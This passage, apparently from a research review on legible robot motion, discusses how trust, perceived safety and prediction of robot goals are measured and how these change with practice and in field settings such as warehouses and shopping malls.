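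In every error, the robot should head for a wrong bin rather than narrowly miss the right one, so that people can detect the error from its path. The hand should move at the same speed along the predictable and legible paths, so that the results include the extra time the longer path takes. Each person could work with both kinds of motion, as long as the errors came in random order.

The observer model from the first section gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose the arm reaches for one of the two cups in the earlier example, the direct reach takes ten seconds, and the supervisor stops the arm once they are 80% sure it is heading for the wrong cup. The benefit of the bowed path then depends on how often the robot is wrong:

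| Share of movements that are wrong | Stopping time, direct path | Stopping time, bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.4 s | 4.6 s |
| A quarter | 8.3 s | 7.9 s |

A supervisor who trusts the robot needs more evidence before stopping it, and by the time they have that evidence, both paths are fairly clear. An experiment with a mostly reliable robot could therefore easily fail to show the benefit. The model also predicts that people will stop an unreliable robot sooner, but in the 2025 experiment they corrected it later, so the new experiment should include both a reliable and an unreliable robot.

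The researchers would also have to compare how often people stop correct movements. If legible motion led people to stop wrong movements sooner but also to stop more correct ones, it might only have made them more inclined to press the button.

A second version could test shared autonomy by making the robot guess the wrong goal on purpose. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) did something similar in a simulation by giving people a goal the robot didn't know. In the new version, researchers could measure how soon people began to steer against the robot and how far the arm traveled toward the wrong object. When the robot guessed right, they could measure how soon the same people let go.

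## Questionnaire evidence on trust and perceived safety

How soon a supervisor stops a robot depends partly on how much they trust it, meaning how willing they are to count on it when something is at stake. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which also cover perceived safety (how unlikely people think the robot is to hurt them), comfort (how at ease they feel near it), and perceived competence (how good they think it is at its job). Someone working beside a small, weak arm may feel perfectly safe but not trust it to pick the right part, or may trust it completely but dislike how close it comes.

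### How studies measure the four judgements

In the tea-order experiment, Dragan and colleagues had people rate statements about all four:

| Judgement | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Trust | "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time" |
| Perceived safety | "I am confident the robot will not hit me as it is moving" |
| Comfort | "I feel uncomfortable with the robot" (scored in reverse) |
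| Perceived competence | "I am confident in the robot's ability to help me" |

The researchers averaged the safety and comfort statements into one scale. The scale also included "I believe the robot likes me", so a person who felt safe but didn't believe the robot liked them would get a lower score.

Other studies define these concepts differently. *Intent-Handover*, the study of which part of an object a robot should grip, divides trust into competence, reliability and benevolence, meaning whether the robot seems to act in the person's interest. It defines perceived safety as how safe people felt about the gripper coming near their hand, and comfort as how natural and effortless it was to take the object and use it, which is close to fluency. Cohen and colleagues measured trust in their four-legged robot with a single question, about trusting it "to move safely around people", which could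 also measure perceived safety.

A finding about "trust" in one study may match a finding about "safety" in another, so readers need to check the questionnaire items before comparing the findings.

### Trust items that also measure coordination

Dragan and colleagues took their trust statements from Hoffman's questionnaire on fluency, and one of them, that the robot does the right thing at the right time, covers timing as well as trust. Someone who trusts a robot might therefore disagree with the statement. In the same way, you would trust a colleague whose work is always correct with an important job, but if she always handed it over when your hands were full, you might not agree that she does the right thing at the right time.

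The same could happen with the tea orders. When HERB moved functionally, people found out late which cup it was fetching and had to hurry. They could have rated the robot lower on this item because of the awkward timing, even if they trusted it to bring the right cup and not hit them. Their main complaint was about coordination, not safety. The lower trust ratings for functional motion therefore partly measure, for a second time, how hard the robot was to work with.

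The trust scale's high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.91) does not rule this out, since it shows only that each person tended to answer the three trust statements similarly.

### Safety scales that also measure surprise

Many studies measure perceived safety with part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a widely used set of scales for people's impressions of robots. People rate their feelings from anxious to relaxed, from agitated to calm, and from quiescent to surprised. The last item runs in the opposite direction from the others, and researchers sometimes forget to reverse it. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the scale at first had an alpha of −0.27, which means that answers to its items were negatively correlated on average. Reversing the item raised alpha to 0.72.

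The surprise item is a more basic problem for research on legible motion, because a person who wrongly predicts what a robot will do is likely to be surprised, and will then score lower on "safety" even if they never felt in danger. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), a study of a medical evacuation robot, even includes predictability itself as one of five items on people's emotional state. It also has people rate safety directly, on a separate scale from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe".

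Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, criticize existing safety scales for concentrating on emotions. They define perceived danger as the expectation of harm from an encounter, real or imagined, and developed 12 questions to measure it. These cover feelings ("How nervous would you feel?"), physical vulnerability ("How likely was the robot to cause pain?"), how menacing the robot seems, and how alert the person would be. They used responses from 340 people who watched videos of robots to choose the questions, then confirmed the scale's structure with another 159. In their data, the new scale predicted people's responses better than Godspeed did, and in a test with a real robot, its scores differed with the robot's speed.

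None of the 12 questions asks about surprise or prediction, so a link between this scale and legible motion would be more informative than if they did. The alertness questions are harder to interpret, because high alertness is scored as danger, while an employer may want people near a robot to stay alert. People's ratings also depend on their existing attitudes. Those with a more negative attitude to robots perceived more danger, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 in the two samples.

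### Crossing a robot's path

The most often cited evidence for a link between legibility and perceived safety comes from *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety in a Virtual Human-Robot Path Crossing Task* (Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch, 2012). The encounter was virtual in that participants watched it on video. The researchers filmed a real robot, a wheeled cylinder 1.2 m tall with no head or eyes, using a camera on a walking person's head.

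The robot came from the left, from the right or head-on. It used either standard navigation software, which treats a person as an obstacle, or a "human-aware" method, which predicts the person's movement so the robot can avoid getting in their way. Each of the 18 participants watched six clips. The researchers stopped each clip just before the robot reacted to the person and asked participants to predict its speed and direction. After watching the rest of the clip, participants rated how well the robot had met their expectations and how anxious, agitated and surprised they felt.

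People correctly predicted both the robot's speed and direction in 22% of the clips with the standard method and 30% with the human-aware one, but the difference was not significant. This is unsurprising, because the clips stopped just as the two methods began to differ. Ratings of how well the robot met expectations were also nearly equal, at 2.59 and 2.69 out of 5. But people felt significantly safer with the human-aware method, which averaged 1.77 compared with 2.21 for the standard one, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (least safe).

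Switching the navigation method changed how safe people felt but did not measurably change legibility. A likely reason is that, when approaching from the side, the human-aware robot stopped to let the person pass, while the standard robot cut across in front of them.

Perceived safety was also correlated with legibility across all the clips. People tended to feel safer when they had predicted the robot's behavior correctly (r = −0.22, where a lower score means safer) and when it had met their expectations (r = −0.29). These correlations are weak, accounting for about 5% and 8% of the variation. The reported p-values, below 0.05 and 0.01, are consistent with treating the 108 answers as independent, but the answers came from only 18 people, some of whom were probably calmer than others throughout.

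Lichtenthäler and colleagues conclude that legibility is a prerequisite for perceived safety, but their data show only that the two are correlated. Some of that correlation is built in, because surprise makes up a third of the safety score. People may also have expected the robot to stop for them, as most did when it approached head-on. When the robot does stop, their prediction is correct and they feel safe, but the feeling of safety may come from the stop itself rather than from having predicted it.

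There was also little fear to reduce. No participants said afterward that they were afraid of the robot, and almost all believed that robots have built-in systems that prevent them from hitting people.

### Knowing the goal or knowing the path

Another experiment from 2012 measured surprise and safety separately. Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Increasing Perceived Value Between Human and Robots*, showed 16 people 12 simulated clips of a robot delivering a folder to one of three tables while a person crossed its path. Halfway through each clip, viewers predicted which table the robot was heading for and how it would change direction. At the end they said whether it had behaved as they expected, and rated its safety, comfort and reliability.

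Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2014), in *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, reanalyzed the answers to find out which kind of predictability mattered more. The table shows the correlations, where positive numbers mean better ratings.

| | Safety | Comfort | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer named the right table | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Viewer predicted the right direction | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
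| Robot behaved as the viewer expected | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Knowing the robot's goal, which legible motion in Dragan's sense is meant to reveal, was not significantly related to any of the ratings. The standard navigation method with which people best identified the robot's goal, naming 83% of tables correctly, had the lowest median safety rating, 3.00 out of 5. One of the human-aware methods had a median of 3.83, with 79% of tables named correctly, but neither the difference in safety rating nor the difference in accuracy was significant.

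Knowing where the robot would go next did relate to perceived safety, about as strongly as in the path-crossing study, even though this safety rating did not include surprise. The surprise item therefore probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result. The finding also agrees with the hallway experiments, in which people benefited from learning which side the robot would pass on but not from learning its destination.

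But in three of the 12 clips, the robot ran into the person. A viewer who hadn't foreseen the crash would be wrong about the path, find the behavior unexpected and rate the robot as unsafe, all because of that one event. The original paper suggests that the crashes explain much of the difference in safety between the navigation methods. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch do not report the correlations without these clips, and they describe the experiment as a pilot.

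The reanalysis also shows that these judgements are hard to separate in practice, since ratings of safety, comfort and reliability correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.90. After a short video, people may have formed only one overall impression of the robot.

### Pairs of people at a cluttered table

The strongest correlations come from an experiment without a robot. In 2024, the group that had tested reaches on crowded tables studied how people make their movements clear to each other. In *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 44 people work in pairs on opposite sides of a table, picking up numbered objects without talking. Each person collected ten objects from a flat layout of 20 and ten from a layout of 40 that included tiered stands, and filled in questionnaires about their partner after each layout.

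People who found their partner's movements more legible also rated the partner higher on everything else:

| Rating of the partner | Correlation with legibility |
|---|---|
| Social intelligence | 0.63 |
| Trust | 0.58 |
| Perceived safety | 0.47 |
| Contribution to the task | 0.39 |

All four are significant (p < 0.001). However, the p-value for the smallest is more consistent with a sample of 88 questionnaires than with one of 44 people, so the researchers probably counted each person twice.

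Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues write that legible movements tend to increase trust, but their experiment can't show this because the researchers didn't tell anyone to move more or less legibly. The same person rated both legibility and trust within a few minutes, and the researchers did not check whether people who gave high legibility ratings had guessed their partner's target sooner. Several people said they could tell which cluster of objects their partner was reaching for, but not which object.

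Legibility and trust ratings could be related even if legibility does not affect trust. Some partners may have known each other, which the researchers did not measure, and friends are likely to trust each other and read each other's movements well. Considerate behavior could also raise all the ratings. When asked what made movements legible, 72% of participants mentioned timing, which often meant that one person waited for the other to go first. A partner who waits is easy to read and also seems safe, cooperative and socially aware.

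The legibility questionnaire, which came from the tea-order experiment, adds to the problem because two of its four statements already credit the robot with social intelligence. One says that the robot can reason about how to make prediction easier, and the other that it was trying to move in a helpful way. This overlap may be why legibility's correlation with social intelligence is the highest.

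### Estimating trust from behavior

People's behavior might reveal trust that they can't or won't report. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm brought over a second beaker and poured its contents into theirs. The researchers told participants they were handling hazardous chemicals, although the beakers held only coarse salt. The supposed danger gave participants a reason to care whether they could trust the robot, which most experiments on legible motion do not provide.

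Each person did the task 16 times. An algorithm varied how long the arm took, how far it stayed from the person's body and how high it poured. From the second round on, people chose which movement made them trust the robot more, the new one or their favorite so far. The researchers then trained a model to predict these 210 choices from measurements such as the person's reaction time, the direction of their head, and the shape of the arm's path.

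The model predicted 84% of the choices correctly, but this figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers added 630 artificial examples based on the real ones, apparently before setting aside examples for testing. Reaction time and attention to the task were the most influential measurements. Neither the measure they call legibility nor the smoothness of the movement was consistently related to trust. Campagna and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred quick, direct movements to smooth ones.

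This result is weak evidence against legible motion because the study measured legibility by the radius of the path's curve, so gentler curves scored as more legible, whereas Dragan's planner often makes a reach legible by bending it. The arm also always went to the same pouring position, so people had no goal to infer.

The model also does not show what causes trust. Curvature changed only as a side effect of the other settings, and the algorithm chose each new movement based on the person's earlier answers. Participants' behavior is also hard to interpret. People moved their heads more during the movements they trusted, whereas some of the tea-order participants had leaned away from the erratic arm. One participant focused more on the task when they trusted the robot, and another focused less. A robot that adjusted to such signals would have to learn what they mean for each person.

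### Where ratings and behavior disagree

Controlled comparisons of different motions are better evidence of cause than any of these correlations. The table compares their effects on ratings and behavior.

| Comparison | Ratings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Tea orders: predictable instead of functional | Trust, safety and all others rose | People inferred the goal and finished sooner |
| Tea orders: legible instead of predictable | No significant change in trust, safety or the others | People inferred the goal 33% sooner |
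| Matching the robot's choice of bin: legible instead of direct | Fluency and capability rose | No clear change |
| Hallway, attentive people: adaptive passing side instead of no legibility term | Competence rose, discomfort did not change significantly | Conflicts ended sooner and people walked more smoothly |
| Hallway, distracted people: the same | No significant change | Conflicts ended sooner |
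| Four-legged robot: body motion instead of no signal | No significant change in trust | Correct predictions rose from 14% to 44% |
| Shared autonomy: legible instead of standard assistance | Intuitiveness and collaboration rose | People steered 27% less |

Ratings rose mostly for qualities closely related to what the motion changed, such as fluency, collaboration and competence. Trust and perceived safety rose clearly only in comparison with an arm that moved erratically. The nearest exception is the experiment in which a small robot crossed people's paths. Average trust was higher when the robot predicted how people would respond to its movements, but it did not plan its motion to be legible.

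In three of the seven rows, behavior changed but ratings did not change significantly. One possible reason is that people who already feel safe have little room to feel safer. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, discomfort was low even without a legibility term. People may also benefit from a movement without noticing it, as the distracted pedestrians seem to have done.

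This makes it less likely that legibility explains the large correlations from the cluttered table. If clearer movement strongly increased trust, the tea-order participants should have trusted the legible robot noticeably more. With only 18 people, that experiment can't rule out a modest effect. But participants' overall impression of the robot would explain both results, because it raises or lowers all the ratings together and barely changes when an arm bends its path by a few centimeters.

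### When higher trust is a problem

Even a proven increase in trust would be good only if the robot deserved it. Campagna and colleagues note that people who trust a robot too little take on too much of the work themselves, while people who trust it too much risk collisions and damaged equipment. Legible motion shows people what a robot is about to do, such as which cup it will reach for, but not whether that choice is correct.

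*ReachVox* (2025) describes a virtual-reality display of the places a robot arm can reach. People who used it reported significantly more trust overall and felt safer cooperating with the robot, but one participant warned that "the increased confidence and safety could lead to carelessness". This is one person's opinion, and a trust questionnaire does not measure whether people behave carelessly.

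Legible motion could lose its benefit if it leads people to trust the robot more and watch it less. As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot makes ten wrong reaches in a day. A supervisor who watches all of them catches six in time if the reaches are direct and nine if they are legible. If the supervisor trusts the legible robot enough to watch only half the time, they would catch four or five, fewer than with direct reaches. They would have to watch more than two thirds of the time for legible motion to help.

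In Liu and colleagues' study of shared autonomy, people let go of the joystick sooner because the robot's motion showed that it had inferred what they wanted. This trust is sensible as long as they take hold again when the motion shows a mistake. To test for it, researchers would need to include some wrong movements and ask about trust after every movement, right or wrong. Ratings should rise after right movements and fall after wrong ones, and legible motion should widen the gap. An average over the whole session would hide this gap, since a robot that people trusted equally in both cases could get the same score.

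## Studies of repeated exposure to a robot's motion

Most participants in the experiments described so far had spent less than an hour with the robot. A factory worker may share a bench with the same robot arm for years, and the advantage of legible motion could change greatly in that time.

The advantage of legible motion could shrink or grow with repeated exposure. People may learn how an efficient robot moves well enough to infer its goal from a direct reach, which would shrink the advantage. Dragan expects this in scenes that aren't inherently ambiguous. But the advantage could grow if people learn to read the exaggeration itself. Someone who has watched an arm swing out to the right fifty times before fetching the right-hand cup may recognize the swing from its first few centimeters.

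The observer model allows both. Suppose practice makes people more sensitive to wasted distance, because they learn how consistently the robot avoids it. In the earlier example with two cups, the model's certainty about the right-hand cup at the halfway point would change as follows:

| Sensitivity per centimeter | Direct path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 96% |
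| 0.8 | 97% | nearly 100% |

The bend adds about 7 percentage points for the least sensitive observer, 11 for the next two and 3 for the most sensitive. If observers become more sensitive with repeated exposure, the bend's advantage could grow during the first days and fade later, and a study that stopped too early would record only the growth.

### Learning how a robot will reach

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested how well people learn a robot's movements from examples. They had 25 people watch online videos of HERB reaching for a bottle on a table. The bottle could stand at any of 15 grid points spaced 15 cm apart. The researchers showed participants example reaches to 13 of these points, from the simplest to the most complex, and told them to try to learn how the robot moves.

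Participants took the same test before and after the examples. In each of six scenes, they saw where the bottle stood and spent a minute imagining how the robot would reach for it. They then watched three reaches, which differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or elbow, and picked the one they had expected or said that none matched. The researchers never told them which reach was the robot's real one.

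Another 24 people did the same with a less natural motion, in which HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do when they reach.

| Motion | Correct before the examples | Correct after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62% | 77% |
| Unnatural | 34% | 48% |

Choosing at random among the three videos would give 33%. Both improvements are significant (p = 0.0035 and p = 0.0084) and almost the same size, so the examples barely changed the gap between the two motions. People who had just studied 13 unnatural reaches were still worse at predicting such reaches than newcomers were at predicting natural ones. When a natural reach was among the options, 48% of those who had studied the unnatural reaches picked it, and 43% picked the reach the robot would actually make.

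Groups who saw 21 or 29 unnatural reaches did no better than the group who saw 13. The group who saw 29 did somewhat worse, though Dragan and Srinivasa warn that this drop could be due to chance.

Learning also transferred poorly. After the natural examples, people were right 84% of the time for bottle positions they had studied, but they did not improve for the two positions the researchers had held back. They still tended to agree that the examples helped them predict what the robot would do in a new situation (5.76 out of 7). The 15-point gain may be an overestimate, because the first test showed participants what they would need to learn.

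### Standing closer after practice

In a further test, 16 people stood as close to the real HERB as they could while still feeling sure that its arm would not hit them during a reach. After watching the example videos, they stood about 19 cm closer (p = 0.003). The questionnaire again did not reflect the change in behavior. Their rating of how comfortable they would feel working next to the robot only went from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7.

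On average, people judged the safe distance well, but half ended up too close: five of the eight who had studied the natural motion and three of the eight who had studied the unnatural one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages overconfidence. With eight people per group, the difference between the two motions is only weak evidence for this. Participants also had to translate what they had seen on video into distances in a room, which could have caused some of the errors.

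### From predicting a path to inferring a goal

Participants in all these tests knew that the robot would reach for the bottle. The study therefore measures predictability for a known goal and is only indirectly relevant to legible motion.

People who know better what to expect from a robot should find a direct reach easier to read. In the two-cup scene, direct reaches to the left and right cups are only 5 cm apart a quarter of the way along, a difference that a newcomer might overlook but an experienced co-worker might notice. The modest gains in the 2014 study suggest that people do not develop this expertise quickly, at least from videos.

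How people practice may matter as much as the amount of practice. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the 2014 training partly as repetition, the first step in a theory of classroom learning. The second step is contrast, in which learners see an example of a concept beside a non-example. To learn to infer a robot's goal, people would watch it reach for the left cup and the right cup, one after the other. A robot that fetches both cups all day provides this contrast without a training program.

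### Legible and direct motion over many rounds

The study closest to a direct comparison over time lasted a single half-hour session. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023), 40 students who had never worked with a robot screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table. Each student did 12 rounds with one kind of motion, either straight to the block or legible, in which the arm first lined up with the block's column in the grid. The researchers also varied the arm's speed and how far it entered the student's working area.

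Legible motion made no significant difference to comfort, either overall (p = 0.57) or in how comfort changed from round to round. Comfort depended instead on whether the arm worked in the person's space. People generally paused more in rounds 2 to 5 than later. With legible motion, they paused considerably more in the early rounds when the arm was slow than when it was fast. Speed made little difference with direct motion. Howell and colleagues speculate that a slow, legible movement looked confusing at first, so people stopped to work out what it meant.

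That would fit the idea that people have to learn to read exaggerated motion. But only five people saw each combination of conditions, and they did not need to know early which block the robot would take. The researchers also did not check whether the legible paths revealed the goal sooner.

In *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019) measured reactions over many more movements. In virtual reality, 14 people worked with two versions of a robot arm that reached for one of three targets. One version always moved in a straight line, while the other kept adjusting its paths to make the person react faster and more accurately. With each version, people did 30 practice trials and then 150 more. Half of them started with the straight-line version.

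Prediction time was measured from the start of the robot's movement until the person reached their own target. It fell by 4.5% with the straight-line arm, which never changed, so the improvement must have come from the people. With the adapting arm, it fell by about 10%. People did worse with the adapting arm than with the straight-line arm in the first few blocks of 15 trials, while it was trying out paths, and better from the sixth block on. The difference in the last block is significant. If the test compared 14 people, its statistic (t = 3.185) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, whereas the paper reports one below 0.001.

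So 180 movements did not teach people to read a straight line as well as they read the adapted paths. The comparison can't show whether people also learned to read the curves, because the robot was changing its paths at the same time. A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence on this. Six new people worked with an arm that started with curved paths derived from 18 earlier participants. The curves changed little over the 150 trials, yet prediction time fell by 20%. People seem to have improved much more with nearly fixed curves than others did with a fixed straight line. However, the targets were arranged differently, the arm still varied its path slightly, and six people are too few for a firm conclusion.

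A robot's movements can also become clearer to people who have had no practice with them. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (2017) reports an experiment with 30 people in which a humanoid robot learned to press buttons in a way that let its partner respond quickly. Movements it had tuned with one person were also more legible to others, so the improvement did not come entirely from that person getting used to the robot.

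### Learning what a signal means

People can learn the meaning of a light much faster than they learned HERB's reaches. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) starts from a pilot study in which 13 people met a robot with car-like turn signals in a hallway. Some thought the blinking light showed which way the robot was going, and others took it as an instruction to go that way.

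In the main experiment, 40 people in four groups of ten each walked once down a 17.5 m hallway toward an oncoming robot. The robot changed lanes at the last moment, always toward the side people usually choose, to provoke as many conflicts as possible. For half the participants, it had already changed lanes once at the far end of the hallway, where they could see it. The shares below are derived from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

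| Condition | Encounters that ended in a conflict |
|---|---|
| No light, no demonstration | 100% |
| Light only | 90% |
| Demonstration only | 70% |
| Light and demonstration | 20% |

The light alone was nearly useless, but it became very effective after a single demonstration (p < 0.01). One demonstration was enough because the light had only two likely meanings, and the demonstration ruled one out. Most museum visitors failed to recognize the yellow sweep, but they might have learned it just as quickly if they had first watched the robot turn.

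Seeing the lane change without a light may also have helped a little (p = 0.07), so people may have learned something from the robot's path alone. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the demonstration also made the path curvier, which could have affected how people walked. Each person met the robot only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would remember the signal a week later.

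Body movements can take longer to learn. *Robot Communication Via Motion* (2018) compared light codes with gestures by an animated underwater robot, such as tilting its whole body to nod. People with little or no training responded faster to the lights. After the most training, the difference in speed was no longer significant, and people's answers were clearly more accurate for the gestures. The comparison may have been unfair to the lights, because the published list gives the same code for "ascend" and "descend", though that could be a misprint.

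Much of this learning happens in the first few encounters. In *Do You See what I See?* (2020), people predicted what robots would do based on what the robots could perceive. On the first trial, 26% were right, rising to 64% on the second and 73% on the third, with no clear gain after that. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, also found that 20 people learned over repeated simulated crossings, whichever display the driverless vehicle used.

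*Sonic Sleight of Hand* (2024) found that sounds distorted people's perception of a robot's movement by about the same amount throughout the experiment, however often they had seen and heard the combinations of movement and sound.

### Studies over several days

No study seems to have compared legible with efficient motion over several sessions or days as of 2026. Most long-term studies of robots have addressed other questions. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, followed people for five weeks to see how their preferences for a robot's approach distance and direction changed. In *The persistence of first impressions*, 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart, and rated how they perceived it. A review, *Long-term interactions with social robots* (2025), found few long-term studies in workplaces, where people are most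 likely to share a workbench with a robot arm.

Recent studies of legible motion involve repetition but mostly report averages. Liu and colleagues compared averages over five trials, which can't show whether the saving in effort was larger on the first trial or the fifth. Wang and colleagues reported average correction times, which have the same limitation.

### Practice, order and novelty in a single session

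A practice round may not give every participant a suitable idea of how the robot moves, though researchers often assume it does. In the 2014 study, people studied 13 examples and still misjudged nearly a quarter of natural reaches. The choice of practice motion also matters. The tea-order experiment used predictable motion in its practice round, so participants were already familiar with one of the motions they later compared.

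The order of the conditions is also a problem, because people may learn from earlier rounds. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, people had passed the robot about two dozen times before their last round began. The researchers balanced the order, but this works less well if people learn more from one motion than from another.

Suppose newcomers take 3.0 seconds to infer the goal of a direct reach and 2.5 seconds for a legible one, and a round of practice saves 0.4 seconds. People who start with direct motion take 3.0 seconds, then 2.1 for the legible reach. People who start with legible motion take 2.5 seconds, then 2.6 for the direct reach. The averages are 2.8 seconds for direct motion and 2.3 for legible motion, so the measured gap is half a second, which is correct.

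If practice with legible motion doesn't help people read direct reaches, the second group takes 3.0 seconds for the direct reach, and the average gap rises to 0.7 seconds, although it is still 0.5 seconds for newcomers. Comparing only each person's first round, as Moon and colleagues did with first handovers, avoids this distortion but leaves less data.

Novelty mainly affects attention and ratings. People probably watch an unfamiliar arm closely, which favors any signal that works only when someone is looking, but after a month they may glance at it much less. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and found that people's ratings fell at first and rose later, changes that a first-day questionnaire would have missed.

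### Measuring the advantage session by session

A study of how the advantage of legible motion changes over time could use a task like the tea orders. One group would work with direct motion and another with legible motion, with both groups attending sessions, for example, twice a week for a month. The robot should pick cups at random so that people can't learn a sequence, and the cups should be close together often enough to keep the goal ambiguous. As in the proposed test of early stopping, the hand should move at the same speed along both kinds of path.

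The main result would be the difference in coordination time between the groups in each session. If the direct group improved from 3.0 to 2.0 seconds over the month and the legible group from 2.0 to 1.9, the legible group's advantage would shrink from 1.0 second to 0.1. If the direct group reached only 2.6 seconds and the legible group 1.2, the advantage would grow to 1.4 seconds. Researchers should report seconds as well as percentages, because if the direct group's time fell from 3.0 to 1.5 seconds and the legible group's from 2.0 to 1.0, the advantage would stay at 33% even though the time saved had halved.

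In the last session, each group could also do some orders with the other group's motion. If the people trained on legible motion read direct reaches as well as the direct group did, they would have learned something general about the robot, but if they did worse, they would have learned to rely on the bend in the legible motion. Testing people on a new arrangement of cups would show whether the learning transfers. In the 2014 study, it did not transfer to the held-back positions.

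The final session should include a few misleading movements, such as a reach that bends toward one cup and ends at the other, because a co-worker who has relied on a robot's bends for a month may have stopped checking where the hand goes. Similarly, in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would come to follow a vehicle's display uncritically. They gave 60 people 50 simulated crossings each, including two failure trials.

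## Observations outside the laboratory

People who have worked around robots for months could best show whether legible motion stays useful, but as of late 2026 no field study seems to have compared it with efficient motion. Researchers have instead asked workers what they want from robots, filmed robots in airports and on sidewalks, and tried out lights, sounds and different ways of avoiding people.

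### What warehouse workers asked for

In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combine five small studies of robots that carry goods through Amazon warehouses, where employees push carts along the same walkways.

| Study | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 24 workers, half with experience of the robot | Discussed how robots should move around people |
| Observation | One of the researchers | Worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present |
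| Turn signals | 16 people | Walked around a robot with signal lights, thinking aloud |
| Proteus robots | 8 workers and 3 managers | Workers walked among the robots, thinking aloud; managers discussed them |
| Acting out encounters | 20 workers and managers | Played the parts of robots and people |

According to the paper's subtitle, motion is the most important thing about such robots. The main figure supporting this comes from the turn-signal study, where participants commented on motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature, excluding the lights, which the researchers kept asking about. But these comments came from 16 people who had just walked around a moving robot. None of the five studies compared legible with efficient motion, so they recorded what people noticed and wanted but didn't test what helped them.

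Above all, workers wanted robots to be consistent, with straight paths, a steady distance from the walls and no sudden reversing. Bending a robot's path to show its goal could easily make it less consistent. Workers also wanted to know each robot's destination, and one suggested putting the number of its drop-off point on a sign on its back. Signaling the destination worked badly in the hallway experiments, but a hallway has only two ends, while a warehouse worker who knows which aisle a robot will enter can choose another.

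Nobody suggested legible motion. When people playing robots met a worker head-on, they signaled which side they would pass on with a blinker or a wave instead of turning early. Fraune and Knepper don't count this as evidence against legible motion and recommend testing it in real encounters. People may not think to ask for cues they use without noticing. During the researcher's shift, workers rarely used the voice and hand signals that their training required at intersections. They relied on context, such as the fact that full pallet jacks usually head for the dock doors.

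Participants wanted robots to keep to one side of an aisle so that people could tell immediately where to pass. This behavior resembles the fixed-side strategy in the hallway experiments.

Warehouse robots often have little room to maneuver. The main walkways were 1.2 to 1.8 m wide, and a cart nearly fills one. Workers settled on a passing side when they were about 3 m apart in the most cluttered areas and up to 15 m apart in open ones, whereas the hallway in the 2026 experiments was 5.8 m long. Safety systems can also interrupt a planned path. The robots sometimes detected reflections on the floor as objects and slowed down or stopped.

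Fraune and Knepper had not yet tested their recommendations on a robot, and they warn that people may dislike what they asked for once they experience it.

### Early and late avoidance in a shopping mall

*Towards a Socially Acceptable Collision Avoidance for a Mobile Robot* (Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a field comparison. It compared two ways for a 1.2 m tall robot to avoid pedestrians in a Japanese shopping mall. One imitated how people avoid each other, so the robot turned aside early. The other sought the most efficient collision-free path, so the robot turned later and less.

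In a first test, 25 people walked toward the robot along a mall corridor. On average, the human-like robot began to turn when it was about 8 m from the person, while the efficient robot was still driving straight eight seconds into the approach. People rated the human-like robot significantly better overall and found it easier to keep walking at their own speed around it.

The robot then drove for two hours with each method among shoppers who had received no instructions. Two coders searched the videos for moments when someone seemed to fear a collision and abruptly changed speed or direction. They found six in 168 encounters with the efficient method and none in 160 with the human-like one (p = 0.03), and the robot hit no one with either method.

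This result is encouraging for legible motion because an early turn shows which side the robot will pass on. But the turn also gives people more room, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone knew sooner where the robot was going. An early move to one side also did better in the 2026 hallway experiments, with the same ambiguity. Each method had only one two-hour test in the mall, so a less attentive crowd could explain part of the difference. No later field trial seems to have repeated the comparison.

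### Museums, campuses, streets and hospitals

A study in a public place can still be much like a laboratory experiment. In the Munich museum, Schreiter and colleagues screened off an area, briefed the visitors and used sounds to mark the start and end of each message. An operator steered the robot. The study compared lights with a humanoid's speech and gestures, but did not compare two kinds of path. People who came across the robot unprepared would probably have understood even less.

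In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied passers-by on a Sydney university campus. A remote-controlled robot stopped in front of a puddle as if unsure whether to go on. Two lenses on the robot flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look inside could read what the problem was. When few people stopped, the researchers added a waving flag, and later a beep.

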